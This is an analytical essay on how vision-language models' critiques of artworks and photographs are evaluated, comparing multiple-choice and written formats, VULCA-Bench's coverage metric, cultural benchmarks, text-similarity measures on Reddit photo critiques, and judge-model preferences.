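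Sher and colleagues also suggest that scores on written answers probably reflect a model's independent knowledge more accurately. The lower scores alone do not establish this, since ambiguity can also make a question harder.

Evidence from people shows that scores can fall by 15 points or more when the answer options are removed, even if the test still measures the same thing, so a drop of that size is not unique to AI. But unlike medical students, models can be thrown off by "(A)" in place of "A." and may have been trained on thousands of questions from the same source. Two formats that are nearly interchangeable for students may therefore still rank models differently.

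The written answers in the medical studies were also very short. Mee and colleagues allowed at most 60 characters, and Sher and colleagues included only questions with answers of one to four words. Schult and Sparfeldt, writing about the international school tests PIRLS and TIMSS, note that written questions are not necessarily better than multiple choice at assessing understanding. They see the advantage of written questions as also testing the ability to make value judgements and combine ideas, and a critic of the plum painting would need to do both.

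## What does a critique demand that a short answer does not?

A critic writing about the plum-blossom painting first has to decide what matters among the branch, the petals, the blank paper and perhaps a seal or a line of verse. A critique that gives each the same space is only an inventory. In a yes/no or multiple-choice test, the question writer has already decided what matters.

Models can go wrong here even when they have the information. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced CII-Bench, a six-option multiple-choice test of what Chinese images imply, in *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* In 36 of the 100 wrong GPT-4o answers they examined, the model had neglected text or some other element in the image. When they asked about that element directly, GPT-4o could often answer correctly.

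A critic also has to tie each claim to something visible. "The blossoms express resilience" is true of thousands of plum paintings, so the critic has to show how this one expresses it, for example through fresh flowers on a bare, broken branch. In *M3R-Bench* (2026), a test of metaphors in paired images and texts, models often overlooked the visual evidence and relied on superficial cues in the text.

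The critic then has to place the painting in a tradition, because only someone who knows how other painters handled plum blossom can tell what is unusual about this one. Finally, the critic has to combine these observations into an interpretation. A critic might argue that the empty paper around the branch suggests winter, so that the sparse brushwork and the symbolism support the same reading.

Short questions can test some of this. *Let Androids Dream* (Zhang and Niu, 2025) describes a six-option question about a comic in which a princess accepts a frog. One model answered that love is not all-powerful, which stays close to the literal scene. With step-by-step reasoning, it answered that princesses can transform frogs, which matches the familiar story but misses the joke. The correct option was that fairy tales don't always carry over to reality, and finding it requires combining the story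 with the comic's twist. The options remove the need to come up with that reading and to decide that it is the one worth giving.

### Panofsky's strata and the five levels

In 1939 the art historian Erwin Panofsky divided interpretation into three levels. Pre-iconographic description identifies forms and objects, such as pale flowers on a dark branch. Iconographic analysis identifies conventional themes and symbols, such as plum blossom standing for resilience. Iconological interpretation looks for the cultural and philosophical meaning behind them, such as the ideals that led scholars to paint plum blossom.

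Yu and colleagues turned these strata into the five levels of VULCA-Bench:

| Level | What it covers | In the plum painting | Panofsky's stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | Colour, line, composition, brushwork | Blossoms on a branch | Pre-iconographic |
| 2. Technical analysis | Medium, materials, craftsmanship, condition | Ink wash | Pre-iconographic, but requires training |
| 3. Cultural symbolism | Motifs, stories, symbolic meanings | Resilience in adversity | Iconographic |
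| 4. Historical context | Period, artist, school, influences | The "Four Gentlemen" tradition | Iconographic and iconological |
| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | Aesthetic theory, cultural values | Spirit resonance and *yijing* ("artistic conception") | Iconological |

Panofsky wrote about Renaissance art, and his categories might fit other traditions badly. Yu and colleagues therefore fill the five levels with each tradition's own concepts, such as *rasa* (the emotional flavour of a work) for Indian art and *wabi-sabi* (the beauty of imperfect and passing things) for Japanese art.

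The levels describe what a statement is about, not its length or who chose the subject, so a test can combine any level with any format. For example, "Which dynasty is this from?" is a level 4 question with a one-word answer, and "Describe the colours" is a level 1 request for free writing.

### Who wrote the critiques, and under what rules

VULCA-Bench contains 7,410 artworks, each with a critique in Chinese and English. Yu and colleagues count eight traditions, but two of these are murals (mainly Buddhist) and the Hermitage Museum's Russian and European court art. The specialists in Chinese and Western art wrote the critiques for these two. Western and Chinese art make up 82% of the collection, while only 151 works are Korean.

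For each tradition, the team listed 25 to 30 "dimensions", or topics that a critique might cover, for a total of 225. The Chinese list includes colour palette at level 1, symbolic motifs at level 3 and spirit resonance at level 5. To make the lists, the team surveyed established art theory, such as Xie He's Six Principles of Chinese painting, and then tagged a sample of expert critiques to see which topics recurred.

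Twelve specialists wrote the critiques and six others reviewed them. All had at least ten years of experience in their field. The writers saw each image with its title, artist and period. Each critique had to cover all five levels and at least 70% of the dimensions for its tradition (21 of the 30 for Chinese art), in at least 150 Chinese characters or 100 English words. The writers also recorded which dimensions they had covered. Critiques below 70% coverage went back for revision or were left out.

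These rules make the texts consistent, but they also push the writers towards a checklist. The English critiques average 280 words, which leaves about 13 words per dimension if a critique covers 21. A critique devoted entirely to the use of empty paper in the plum painting might be more illuminating and still fail the 70% rule. Writing critiques also takes a lot of time. Two people wrote them for 4,237 Western and Hermitage works, which would take each person more than 400 working days at five critiques a day.

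### What five models covered

To compare models, Yu and colleagues use a coverage rate:

coverage = number of dimensions detected in the critique / number of dimensions listed for the tradition

Software detects a dimension by searching for keywords and their synonyms, so either "chiaroscuro" or "light-dark contrast" counts for the same Western dimension. If a critique of a Chinese painting contains keywords for 18 of the 30 dimensions, it gets 60%.

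In a pilot, five models wrote English critiques of 336 artworks, 48 from each tradition except the Hermitage. The table shows the share of dimensions the critiques covered.

| Model | All levels | Levels 1–2 | Levels 3–5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.4% | 89.2% | 58.1% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7% | 85.6% | 54.3% | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 87.1% | 46.8% | 40.3 |
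| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 64.8% | 84.3% | 48.2% | 36.1 |
| GLM-4V-Flash | 58.2% | 78.4% | 40.7% | 37.7 |

Every model's coverage of the dimensions was 31 to 40 points lower at the higher levels. Yu and colleagues conclude that cultural understanding is hierarchical, but the falling averages show only that the higher levels are harder to cover. In a hierarchy, success at one level would depend on success at the levels below it, yet a model can write about spirit resonance without using any visual information about the brushwork.

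They also describe three recurring kinds of error. In the first, a model uses a cultural term without explaining it. GPT-4o wrote that a Song dynasty landscape scroll embodied spirit resonance, then repeated the term instead of saying where it could be seen. The expert pointed to layers of mist, varied brushstrokes and empty space.

The second kind is anachronism. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 described a Dutch market scene from the 1560s as a *vanitas*, a reminder of death typical of the following century. The expert correction was *pronkstilleven*, a display of luxury goods, but that term is arguably anachronistic too, since art historians usually reserve it for still lifes from the 1640s onwards. The third kind is confusing one tradition with another. Gemini-2.5-Pro mistook a Persian miniature for a Mughal one with Hindu elements, although the inscriptions were in a Persian style of script.

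A multiple-choice question could have caught the wrong century or tradition. The empty use of "spirit resonance" was the only error that took a written explanation to expose, because a model that knows the term could easily pick it from a list. The keyword measure would miss this error, since GPT-4o used the right words.

### How much of the gap is real?

The coverage rate records whether a critique mentions a topic. A model that wrote "the plum blossom symbolises wealth" could get credit for symbolism, while one that described flowers surviving the snow might get none if it used no listed word. In a related study of 15 models, *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that keyword measures can't show whether a critic has interpreted a concept correctly, and they add a judge model with a rubric.

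The measure does better as a rough count of topics. On 50 critiques, it correlated at 0.82 with the number of dimensions that people found. Experts estimated that 78% of the keyword matches were right, and stuffing a text with keywords produced only 31% coverage. The measure is less reliable at the higher levels, though. It agreed with a check based on similarity of meaning 94% of the time at levels 1–2 and 81% at levels 3–5, so some of the apparent gap may come from missed or mistaken matches.

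The experts' critiques also cover a smaller share of the dimensions at the higher levels, 70–89% at levels 3–5 compared with at least 93% at levels 1–2. If experts typically cover 96% at the lower levels and 80% at the higher ones, Gemini-2.5-Pro covers 93% and 73% as much as an expert, respectively. Measured relative to experts, its gap between the lower and higher levels shrinks from 31 points to 20, and GPT-4o's from 40 to 32. This comparison is rough, because the experts recorded their own coverage while software searched the models' texts for keywords. It also favours the experts, who had to revise any critique that covered less than 70% of the list and might well have left out more if they had written freely.

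A second experiment raises a more serious doubt. Yu and colleagues ran the coverage measure on critiques of Chinese and Western art alone. Without example critiques in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 99.8% and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored 100%, which leaves no room for a gap between levels. They attribute these scores to the fuller keyword lists for the two traditions. If they are right, much of the pilot's gap might reflect thin keyword lists for the other traditions.

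That explanation does not fit their other results. On the full collection, GPT-4o scored 63.5% and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored 64.1%. Chinese and Western works make up 82% of that collection, so scores of nearly 100% on those works alone would have brought each model's total to about 82%. Something other than the choice of traditions must have differed between the experiments, such as the prompt or the way the software counted. Until someone reruns the experiments under the same conditions, the 31–40 points are weak evidence about the size of any gap.

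Adding three expert critiques from the same tradition to the prompt as examples reduced DeepSeek-VL2's coverage from 98.5% to 57.8% and GPT-4o's from 99.8% to 84.3%, while two Claude models lost less than two points. It is unclear why. Yu and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt distracted the models or that they copied the style of the examples. The models may also have become more selective, which would lower a count of topics even if the critiques got better.

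### Cultural questions with short answers

Even a well-measured gap between a model's scores on POPE and VULCA-Bench would not show that short answers had hidden a weakness, because POPE's questions are about chairs and refrigerators, while VULCA-Bench requires critiques of paintings. A model that does well on POPE and badly on VULCA-Bench may struggle with writing critiques, with cultural knowledge, or with both. Tests that keep the cultural content but use short answers can separate these explanations.

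Models also struggled with these tests. CII-Bench has 800 questions about 698 images, including 130 about traditional Chinese culture. In 2024 the best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, answered 64.4% correctly, while three Chinese doctoral students averaged 78.2% and random guessing would get 16.7%. GPT-4o got 54.1% overall and 51.8% on traditional culture. Yu and colleagues cite these two GPT-4o scores as evidence that models lack cultural understanding, so in this case a multiple-choice test did detect the weakness.

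The students' scores dropped more on traditional culture than the models' did, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do significantly worse on it than on other subjects. The students scored 65.9%, about 12 points below their overall average, while Qwen2-VL-72B dropped less than 5 points and GPT-4o about 2. The best model was only 6 points behind the students on these questions, probably because the questions require specialised knowledge that educated people often lack.

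*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced CulturalVQA, a set of 2,378 questions without answer options about images from 11 countries. People who know the cultures wrote the questions, and the expected answers average 1.73 words. Some questions concern symbolism, which is level 3 in VULCA-Bench's scheme. When asked what an ornament signified in Nigerian culture, GPT-4o replied "Coral Beads", which names the object, while the human answer was royalty.

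GPT-4o was the best model on CulturalVQA, averaging 61%, with results ranging from 43% for Nigeria to 76% for Brazil. When Awal and colleagues compared each person's answer with those of others from the same culture, people scored between 55% and 85%, depending on the country. So even people who know a culture often give different short answers to these questions.

*GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used several formats to test models' knowledge of 728 traditions and events from 144 countries, such as a Japanese method of making silk. Models averaged 85% when choosing the country of origin from a list and 81% when choosing the region. On questions about images that required a short written answer, the best model, GPT-4o, scored only about 25%. Format may not explain the whole gap, because the written questions asked about specific details rather than broad origins, and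 an answer had to begin with the exact expected words to be marked correct. A more lenient judge model gave higher scores.

GIMMICK also has models name a tradition or describe it in free text. Yu and colleagues overlook these two tasks when they call GIMMICK a set of recognition tasks. Models scored 10–20 points higher on describing than on naming, although a description is much longer. Schneider and colleagues think this is because a model can describe a tradition without knowing its exact name. Requiring a longer answer does not necessarily make a test harder, especially if a judge gives credit for partly correct answers.

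Cultural content is not always difficult either. In *CultureVLM* (2025), GPT-4o scored 84.7% on recognising cultural items in images, 90.9% on knowledge about them and 96.2% on reasoning about scenes. It scored lowest on recognition, although the five levels might suggest that recognition questions would be the easiest. A question's difficulty depends at least as much on the particular facts and the wrong options as on its level.

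Scores on CII-Bench have risen unevenly since 2024. Zhang and Niu report 64.5% for Claude-4.6-Sonnet on the full test, almost the same as the best result from 2024. On 50 questions they selected from the test, Grok-4.6 and Gemini-3.8-flash both scored 84% in September 2026, while GPT-5.6-Sol scored 58% and Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 54%. The 84% scores are above the students' average on the full test, but only six of the 50 images concern traditional culture. The results above for CulturalVQA and GIMMICK come from GPT-4o and other models of its time, so they are a poor guide to current models' knowledge.

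### The same images in both formats

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of format. For the traditional paintings in CII-Bench, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write free descriptions and then score them from 1 to 5 against human-written interpretations. The average score was 2.71. They conclude that GPT-4o can identify surface features of the paintings but has trouble interpreting their deeper cultural meaning.

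A rubric score of 2.71 is hard to compare with 51.8% on the multiple-choice questions. Correcting for guessing among six options lowers 51.8% to 42%, and rescaling 2.71 so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100% gives 43%. The near match is a coincidence, because the developers could have worded the rubric more strictly or generously.

Zhang and Niu gave a larger set of models 100 images, 50 with English and 50 with Chinese questions. Each image had one six-option question, usually about its implied meaning. The models also had to state that meaning in their own words, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5. These are the results for seven of them:

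| Model | English, six options | English, written | Chinese, six options | Chinese, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 88% | 3.06 | 80% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 3.08 | 76% | 4.02 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 84% | 3.80 | 82% | 4.00 |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 76% | 3.82 | 76% | 3.96 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 2.94 | 58% | 3.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72% | 1.56 | 56% | 3.12 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 60% | 3.46 | 62% | 3.86 |

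Gemini-3.1-pro tied for first on the English multiple-choice questions but wrote weaker interpretations than Claude-4-Sonnet, which scored 28 points lower on those questions. Across the 25 models that worked without web search or extra prompting stages, the rank correlation between the two formats is about 0.5 for the English images and 0.6 for the Chinese ones.

These correlations are too uncertain to show that the formats measure different abilities. With 50 questions, a score has a margin of error of 11–13 points, so two multiple-choice tests of this size would also rank similar models differently. Test conditions also varied, because Zhang and Niu tested the newest models through an outside service. When they reran GPT-4o through that service, its English multiple-choice score was 52% instead of 74%, a larger difference than most of those between models.

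Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score of 1.56 on the English images probably does not reflect its understanding. It scored 3.12 on the Chinese images, and a much smaller model from the same family scored 2.34 on the English ones. *MetaphorStar* (Zhang, Niu and Li, 2026) suggests that the 72B model had adapted too closely to multiple-choice tests, but Zhang and Niu state in *Let Androids Dream* that they did not identify the cause of the low score. When they had the model describe the image, search for background and then interpret the image, its score rose to 3.62.

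*MetaphorStar* also reports a case in which training moved scores on the two formats in opposite directions. After fine-tuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 46% to 28% on multiple choice, while its written score rose from 2.34 to 3.66. The researchers attribute this to the judge model, which they think scored long answers with contradictory views as if they were thorough. If so, the rise in the written score was misleading.

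Neither experiment tests everything a critic does. Zhang and Niu told the models to give only the metaphor, to be concise and not to describe the image. This instruction told the models in advance that the image had a hidden meaning and that they should write about it. The related study of 15 models has a similar limitation, because its prompt told the models to cover all five levels.

### Separating content from format

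A better experiment would test the same claims about the same paintings in every format. For each painting, experts would list claims at all five levels and mark the ones that a good critique should include. For the plum painting, these might be that the artist used ink wash, that the blossoms stand for resilience and that the empty paper adds to the sense of winter. Each claim would then appear in four versions:

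- a multiple-choice question, with wrong options that are equally tempting at every level
- a short question without options, such as "What does this plant symbolise?"
- a request for a paragraph on a named topic, such as the symbolism of the plant
- a free critique, with no topics named

Each version needs a new conversation so that the multiple-choice options don't influence the model's critique. The models should get the same title and date each time, or neither. Scorers should use one standard to decide whether an answer makes the claim correctly, and adjust the multiple-choice scores for guessing.

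With *Q* for the corrected share of claims that a model gets right in multiple choice and *C* for the share that it makes correctly in its critiques, the effect of the format on the gap between levels is

(*C*<sub>lower</sub> − *C*<sub>higher</sub>) − (*Q*<sub>lower</sub> − *Q*<sub>higher</sub>).

Suppose a model gets 90% of the lower-level claims and 60% of the higher-level ones right in multiple choice, and 80% and 40% in its critiques. The gap between the levels is 30 points in multiple choice and 40 in the critiques. The content would then account for 30 of those 40 points, and writing a critique would add the other 10. If writing a critique added almost nothing to the gap, a multiple-choice test of cultural content would reveal the same weakness with much less work.

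The two middle versions would help explain any difference. A model that writes a good paragraph about symbolism on request but leaves symbolism out of its critiques has trouble choosing what matters. If it picks "resilience" from a list but can't connect it to the painting when asked for a paragraph, it has trouble with explanation. Researchers could also continue each conversation after the critique and ask about the claims the model left out, to find out whether it knew them.

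Art historians would also have to do all four tasks, because they leave things out of their critiques too, and without their results we couldn't tell how much omission is normal. All four versions would also need blind scores. The hardest part would be deciding whether a critique makes a given claim, because a good critic may express it in words that aren't on any of the experts' lists.

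## Can critiques be scored by their likeness to human ones?

Keyword lists miss claims that a critic puts in unexpected words. Researchers can instead collect human-written reference critiques of the same image and use software to measure how closely a model's critique resembles them. This is cheap and needs no list of approved topics, but it assumes that a critique is better the more it resembles a human one.

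### Four ways to compare two texts

ROUGE-L, the simplest of four common measures, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is usually 2*L* / (*m* + *n*), which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a person wrote of the plum painting, "The plum blossoms stand out against the empty paper." A model that writes "Blank space makes the flowers striking" makes much the same point, but the texts share only the word "the", so its score is 2/15, or 0.13. "The blossoms disappear against the empty paper" means the opposite but scores 12/16, or 0.75.

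BERTScore compares meanings rather than spellings. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) describe it in *BERTScore*, a language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called a vector, that depends on the surrounding text. Software then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "flowers" can match "blossoms". Even unrelated sentences get fairly high raw scores, so evaluators often rescale them:

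rescaled score = (raw score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences, so a rescaled score of zero means two texts are about as similar as two random sentences. A negative score means they are less similar than that.

The third measure represents each whole critique as one vector. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced a widely used method for this. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two critiques' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. Two critiques of a butterfly photograph can score high because both are about butterflies and photography, even if one praises what the other criticises.

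BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is a language model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. It learned first from millions of automatically altered Wikipedia sentences and then from human ratings, mostly of translated news sentences. A hundred-word photo critique is very different from that material. BLEURT scores also have no natural zero, so they are useful only for comparison.

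None of the four measures takes the image as input. If a model describes a bird that isn't in the plum painting, the score falls only as much as the sentence about the bird makes the text less like the references.

### Models and people on 1,227 Reddit photos

A 2026 study applied all four measures to critiques from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where amateur and professional photographers ask for feedback. For each of 1,227 posts, it compared three highly ranked human critiques with critiques by eight open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models received each post's photograph, title and text.

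The researchers tried eight prompts. Some suggested topics such as composition and lighting, some set a word limit, and two asked for three different critiques in one reply. In the main condition, the prompt asked for 50–150 words and suggested no topics. The researchers calculated similarity scores for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, only in that condition.

Each model wrote three critiques per photograph, which makes nine possible pairings with the three human critiques. The researchers matched each model critique with the human one it most resembled and averaged the three best matches:

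model score = ⅓ [max *s*(*m*₁, *h*) + max *s*(*m*₂, *h*) + max *s*(*m*₃, *h*)]

Here *s* is one of the similarity measures, and each maximum is over the three human critiques *h*. Taking the best match makes sense because a model that agrees with one commenter shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with the other two. For the human baseline, the researchers matched each human critique with the closer of the other two.

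These are the scores of six models in the main condition:

| Critic | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Embedding cosine | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.142 | 0.099 | 0.621 | −0.60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.615 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.641 | −0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.648 | −0.88 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 0.632 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.649 | −0.88 |
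| People, against each other | 0.147 | 0.114 | 0.514 | −1.08 |

All nine models scored above the human baseline on embedding cosine and BLEURT and at or below it on ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Whether the models seem to critique photographs as people do therefore depends on the metric.

The baseline is low because people write about different things. On 8% of the posts, the human critiques had a negative BERTScore, so they were less alike than random sentences. *References Matter* (2025) measured how similar people's summaries of the same document are and found average ROUGE-L scores of 0.25–0.29 in three collections. Photo critiques score only 0.147, even though that score uses the best match and the summary scores are averages over all the references.

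Models' critiques resemble human critiques more than human critiques resemble each other, probably because the models cover more aspects of an image. If one person writes about the crop and another about the light, their critiques have little in common, but a critique that mentions both overlaps with each.

The matching also slightly favours the models, because each model critique is compared with three human critiques and each human critique with only two. All three of a model's critiques can also match the same human one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with two references for everyone, and again with a rule that no reference could be used twice. Scores fell, but no model moved from one side of the human baseline to the other. Under the stricter rule, Qwen2-VL-7B's BERTScore fell by 59% and the human score by 39%, because the model's three critiques had often matched the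 same human one.

### Shorter critiques and missing photos

Human critiques averaged 54 words, while the models averaged 240–397 words when given no word limit. Shortening the models' critiques raised the two stricter scores, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. When Gemma-4-31B's critiques went from about 380 words to 37, its ROUGE-L rose from 0.101 to 0.163 and its BERTScore from −0.073 to 0.175. Both scores moved from below the human baseline to above it, though the model and the photographs were the same.

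The ROUGE-L formula explains why. A score of 0.101 for a 380-word critique against a 54-word reference implies that the two texts share about 22 words in the same order. A score of 0.163 for a 37-word critique implies about 7. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages, but they show that a shorter critique can share far fewer words with the reference and still score higher. Many of the shared words are probably common words such as "the", "a" and "of".

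Embedding cosine hardly depends on length, and Gemma's stayed between 0.62 and 0.65 whenever it wrote one critique at a time. To test whether this score depends on the photograph, the researchers had models critique 500 of the posts without the photograph, and again with a photograph from another post, keeping each post's title and text the same. The table shows embedding cosine in the main condition.

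| Model | Right photo | No photo | Wrong photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.598 | 0.603 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.643 | 0.598 | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.649 | 0.579 | 0.544 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.579 | 0.541 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.541 | 0.527 |

Withholding the photograph lowered the score by only 0.03 on average across the models and prompts tested. Even without it, every model scored above the 0.514 that human critiques scored when compared with each other, although that baseline comes from the full set of posts. Because models can score this well without seeing the photograph, the score does not measure how well they understand it.

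The text of a post often reveals what matters in the photograph. One user wrote that the butterfly was out of focus and asked about the composition. A model can write several plausible sentences in response without seeing the image, much as models answer test questions about images they were never shown.

The effect of removing the photograph varied between models. Scores fell by 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and 0.094 for Kimi-K2.6, but rose slightly for LLaVA-1.6. The strongest models therefore seem to get more of their critique from the image. Part of Kimi's drop may be due to refusals, which don't resemble human critiques. Without a photograph, it declined to write a critique for 11% of the posts, compared with about 1% or fewer for the other models.

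A wrong photograph lowered the score by 0.10 on average, and by at least 0.08 for every model and prompt. This is good evidence that the models use the image they are given. But it can't show how much the right image helps, because a model with a wrong photograph describes things that aren't in the right one, while a model without a photograph keeps to the text of the post. Testing only wrong photographs would have made the right one seem about three times as important as it was.

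### Which critiques did judge models prefer?

Likeness to human critiques is a poor measure of whether a critique would help the photographer. The researchers therefore gave four judge models the photograph, the post and two unlabelled critiques, one by a model and one by a person, and asked which would be more useful. They told the judges to consider how specific and actionable each critique was and whether it dealt with what was visible. The table shows how often each judge chose the model's critique in the main condition, with 100 posts per model.

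| Critiques by | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini-3.1-Pro as judge | Claude-Opus-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% |

Different judges compared the same 100 pairs, and the share in which they preferred InternVL3-8B's critique to the human one ranged from 9% to 81%. The researchers conclude that, for all but the strongest models, the verdict depends on the judge.

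Most of the disagreement in the table comes from GPT-4o, the oldest of the four judges. The other three all preferred human critiques to those of the two small models, and the critiques of all four larger models to human ones, though Claude's 52% for Qwen3.5 is practically a tie. Gemini and Claude, which come from different companies, chose the same critique in 85.8% of pairs, while GPT-4o and Claude did so in 52.4%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may favour the small models because developers often train open models on its outputs. GPT-4o's results are a reason not to use it as the only judge, but they do not show that judge models in general disagree so widely.

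Length affected the judgements too. When the prompt asked for 30–60 words, every judge chose the models' critiques less often, by 6 to 19 points on average. Claude then preferred people to Qwen3.5 and Gemma as well. All four judges still preferred GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 to people, choosing them 64% to 93% of the time, so their lead doesn't depend on writing more. A judge favouring its own writing doesn't explain GPT-5.5's result either, because the Gemini and Claude judges also preferred it. However, all four judges are language models and may favour fluent, well-organised text in a way that photographers don't.

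Embedding cosine matches the judges' preferences much better than BLEURT does. Across the six models, the rank correlation between embedding cosine and the judges' average preference is about 0.8. BLEURT ranks the models in almost exactly the reverse of the judges' order, with the two small models first and Kimi-K2.6 last. Six models are too few to establish either relationship, but anyone choosing a critique-writing model from this group by BLEURT score would have picked the one the judges liked least.

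### Do model and human critiques make the same points?

The judges agreed much better when the researchers asked how similar two critiques were in substance. The researchers told them to ignore length and style and to use a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), with 2 for "mostly different" and 3 for "half similar". Two human annotators rated 150 of the same pairs, 50 for each of three models. They averaged 2.59, and the judges' averages ranged from 1.81 to 2.57.

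In a larger comparison that only the judges rated, GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 2.65. Just 13% of all pairs got a 4 or 5. The critiques the judges found most useful were therefore still quite unlike the human ones.

The ratings are not very precise. The two annotators gave the same rating to 32% of the pairs and were within one point of each other on 74%, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43. The judges agreed with the annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with each other.

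A larger problem is that every pair contained one model critique and one human critique. The ratings show that models and people mostly make different points. But without ratings for pairs of human critiques, we can't tell whether 2.59 is low, or whether a model differs from a person more than two people differ from each other. Two commenters on the same photograph might also get a 2, which would fit the low human baselines on ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

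### Broad critiques and selective ones

Models and people differ most clearly in what they mention. The researchers used lists of keywords to detect seven aspects of photography in each critique. The table shows the share of critiques that mention each aspect. The last column is for Gemma with the 30–60 word limit, which produced critiques averaging 49 words, slightly shorter than people's.

| Aspect | People | GPT-5.5 | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B, short |
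|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 48% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Subject | 36% | 82% | 73% | 49% |
| Technique | 34% | 63% | 75% | 51% |
| Lighting | 23% | 78% | 76% | 57% |
| Colour | 22% | 69% | 57% | 36% |
| Exposure | 11% | 36% | 43% | 28% |
| Mood | 11% | 64% | 67% | 41% |

In the main condition, all nine models mentioned composition in more than 97% of their critiques, although the prompt didn't suggest it. Length explains part of the difference from human critiques, since Gemma mentioned fewer aspects when it wrote less. But even when its critiques were as long as human ones, Gemma mentioned every aspect more often than people did.

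Keywords exaggerate the gap, because people tend to use plainer language. One commenter wrote that the butterfly photograph was "a bit tight on the left side", a comment on composition that uses none of the listed words. On 200 posts, the researchers compared the keyword counts with GPT-4o's readings of the same critiques. Averaged over the seven aspects, Gemma's coverage was 59% by keyword, about twice people's 28%. By GPT-4o's reading it was 67%, about one and a half times people's 45%. GPT-4o's readings are also generous. GPT-4o credited one comment with discussing colour for the phrase "nice monarch", which names the butterfly.

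Yu and colleagues also counted topics by keyword, but in VULCA-Bench a critique scores higher if it covers more of the listed topics. The Reddit researchers treat such broad coverage as a lack of selectivity. The same GPT-5.5 critiques would therefore look better than people's by VULCA-Bench's standard and less discerning by the Reddit researchers' standard. Counting topics can't show which standard is right, because that depends on whether the extra remarks were worth making.

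A model's critiques of the same photograph are also more alike than human critiques are. When the researchers had a model write three separate critiques of one photograph in the main condition, the critiques had an embedding cosine of 0.80–0.96 with each other, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 for the three human critiques of a photograph. Asking for three different critiques in a single reply lowered the models' figure to 0.71–0.79.

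This comparison is less fair to the models than it looks, because the human critiques came from three people. One person who critiqued the same photograph three times, without remembering the earlier attempts, would probably repeat a lot too. The repetition matters when a model replaces a whole forum, because a photographer who asks one model three times will get roughly the same opinion each time, while three commenters may notice different problems.

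### Is it a fault to differ from people?

Likeness is a reasonable goal only if the references are good. Vera Nieto, Celona and Fernandez-Labrador (2022), who collected 220,000 comments from the same forum for *Understanding Aesthetics with Language*, describe its users as hobbyists and professionals. The forum's rules say that direct replies to a post must critique the photograph, which keeps out much of the chatter, but nobody checks commenters' qualifications. *The Photographer Eye* (2025) nevertheless uses "expert-level" to describe a dataset built from the discussions of more than 107,000 forum users. The Reddit study is more careful. It describes the comments as often partial, casual and uneven in quality, and uses "human-like" to mean resembling these commenters.

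One of their examples shows that likeness, usefulness and accuracy don't always go together. A user had photographed a friend's wood-burned art for sale, and parts of the photo were blurred. One commenter recommended a narrower aperture, which keeps more of a scene in focus. Another also complained about the blur but called the aperture "slightly too narrow" and suggested opening it wider, which would make the blur worse.

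GPT-5.5 and Gemma-4-31B correctly recommended a narrower aperture. Each critique is scored against its closest reference, so a model that copied the second comment word for word would have got a perfect ROUGE-L score for advice that makes the photograph worse. Qwen2-VL-7B made a different mistake and praised the blur as "a pleasing bokeh effect", which is fair praise for many photographs but not for one meant to show a product clearly.

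A critique can also be accurate without being useful. The user with the butterfly photograph had set the focus problem aside and asked about the composition, but LLaVA-1.6 discussed the focus first, making accurate points that the user already knew. Qwen3.5 answered the question and, like one of the commenters, criticised the grey background.

Some questions have no single correct answer. When a user asked whether a moody picture of a trailer was too dark, two of the three commenters shown in the study thought so and one did not. Gemma's answer was yes and GPT-5.5's was no, but both included advice to brighten the shadows slightly, as one commenter's did. One advantage of having several references is that either answer could get a high likeness score.

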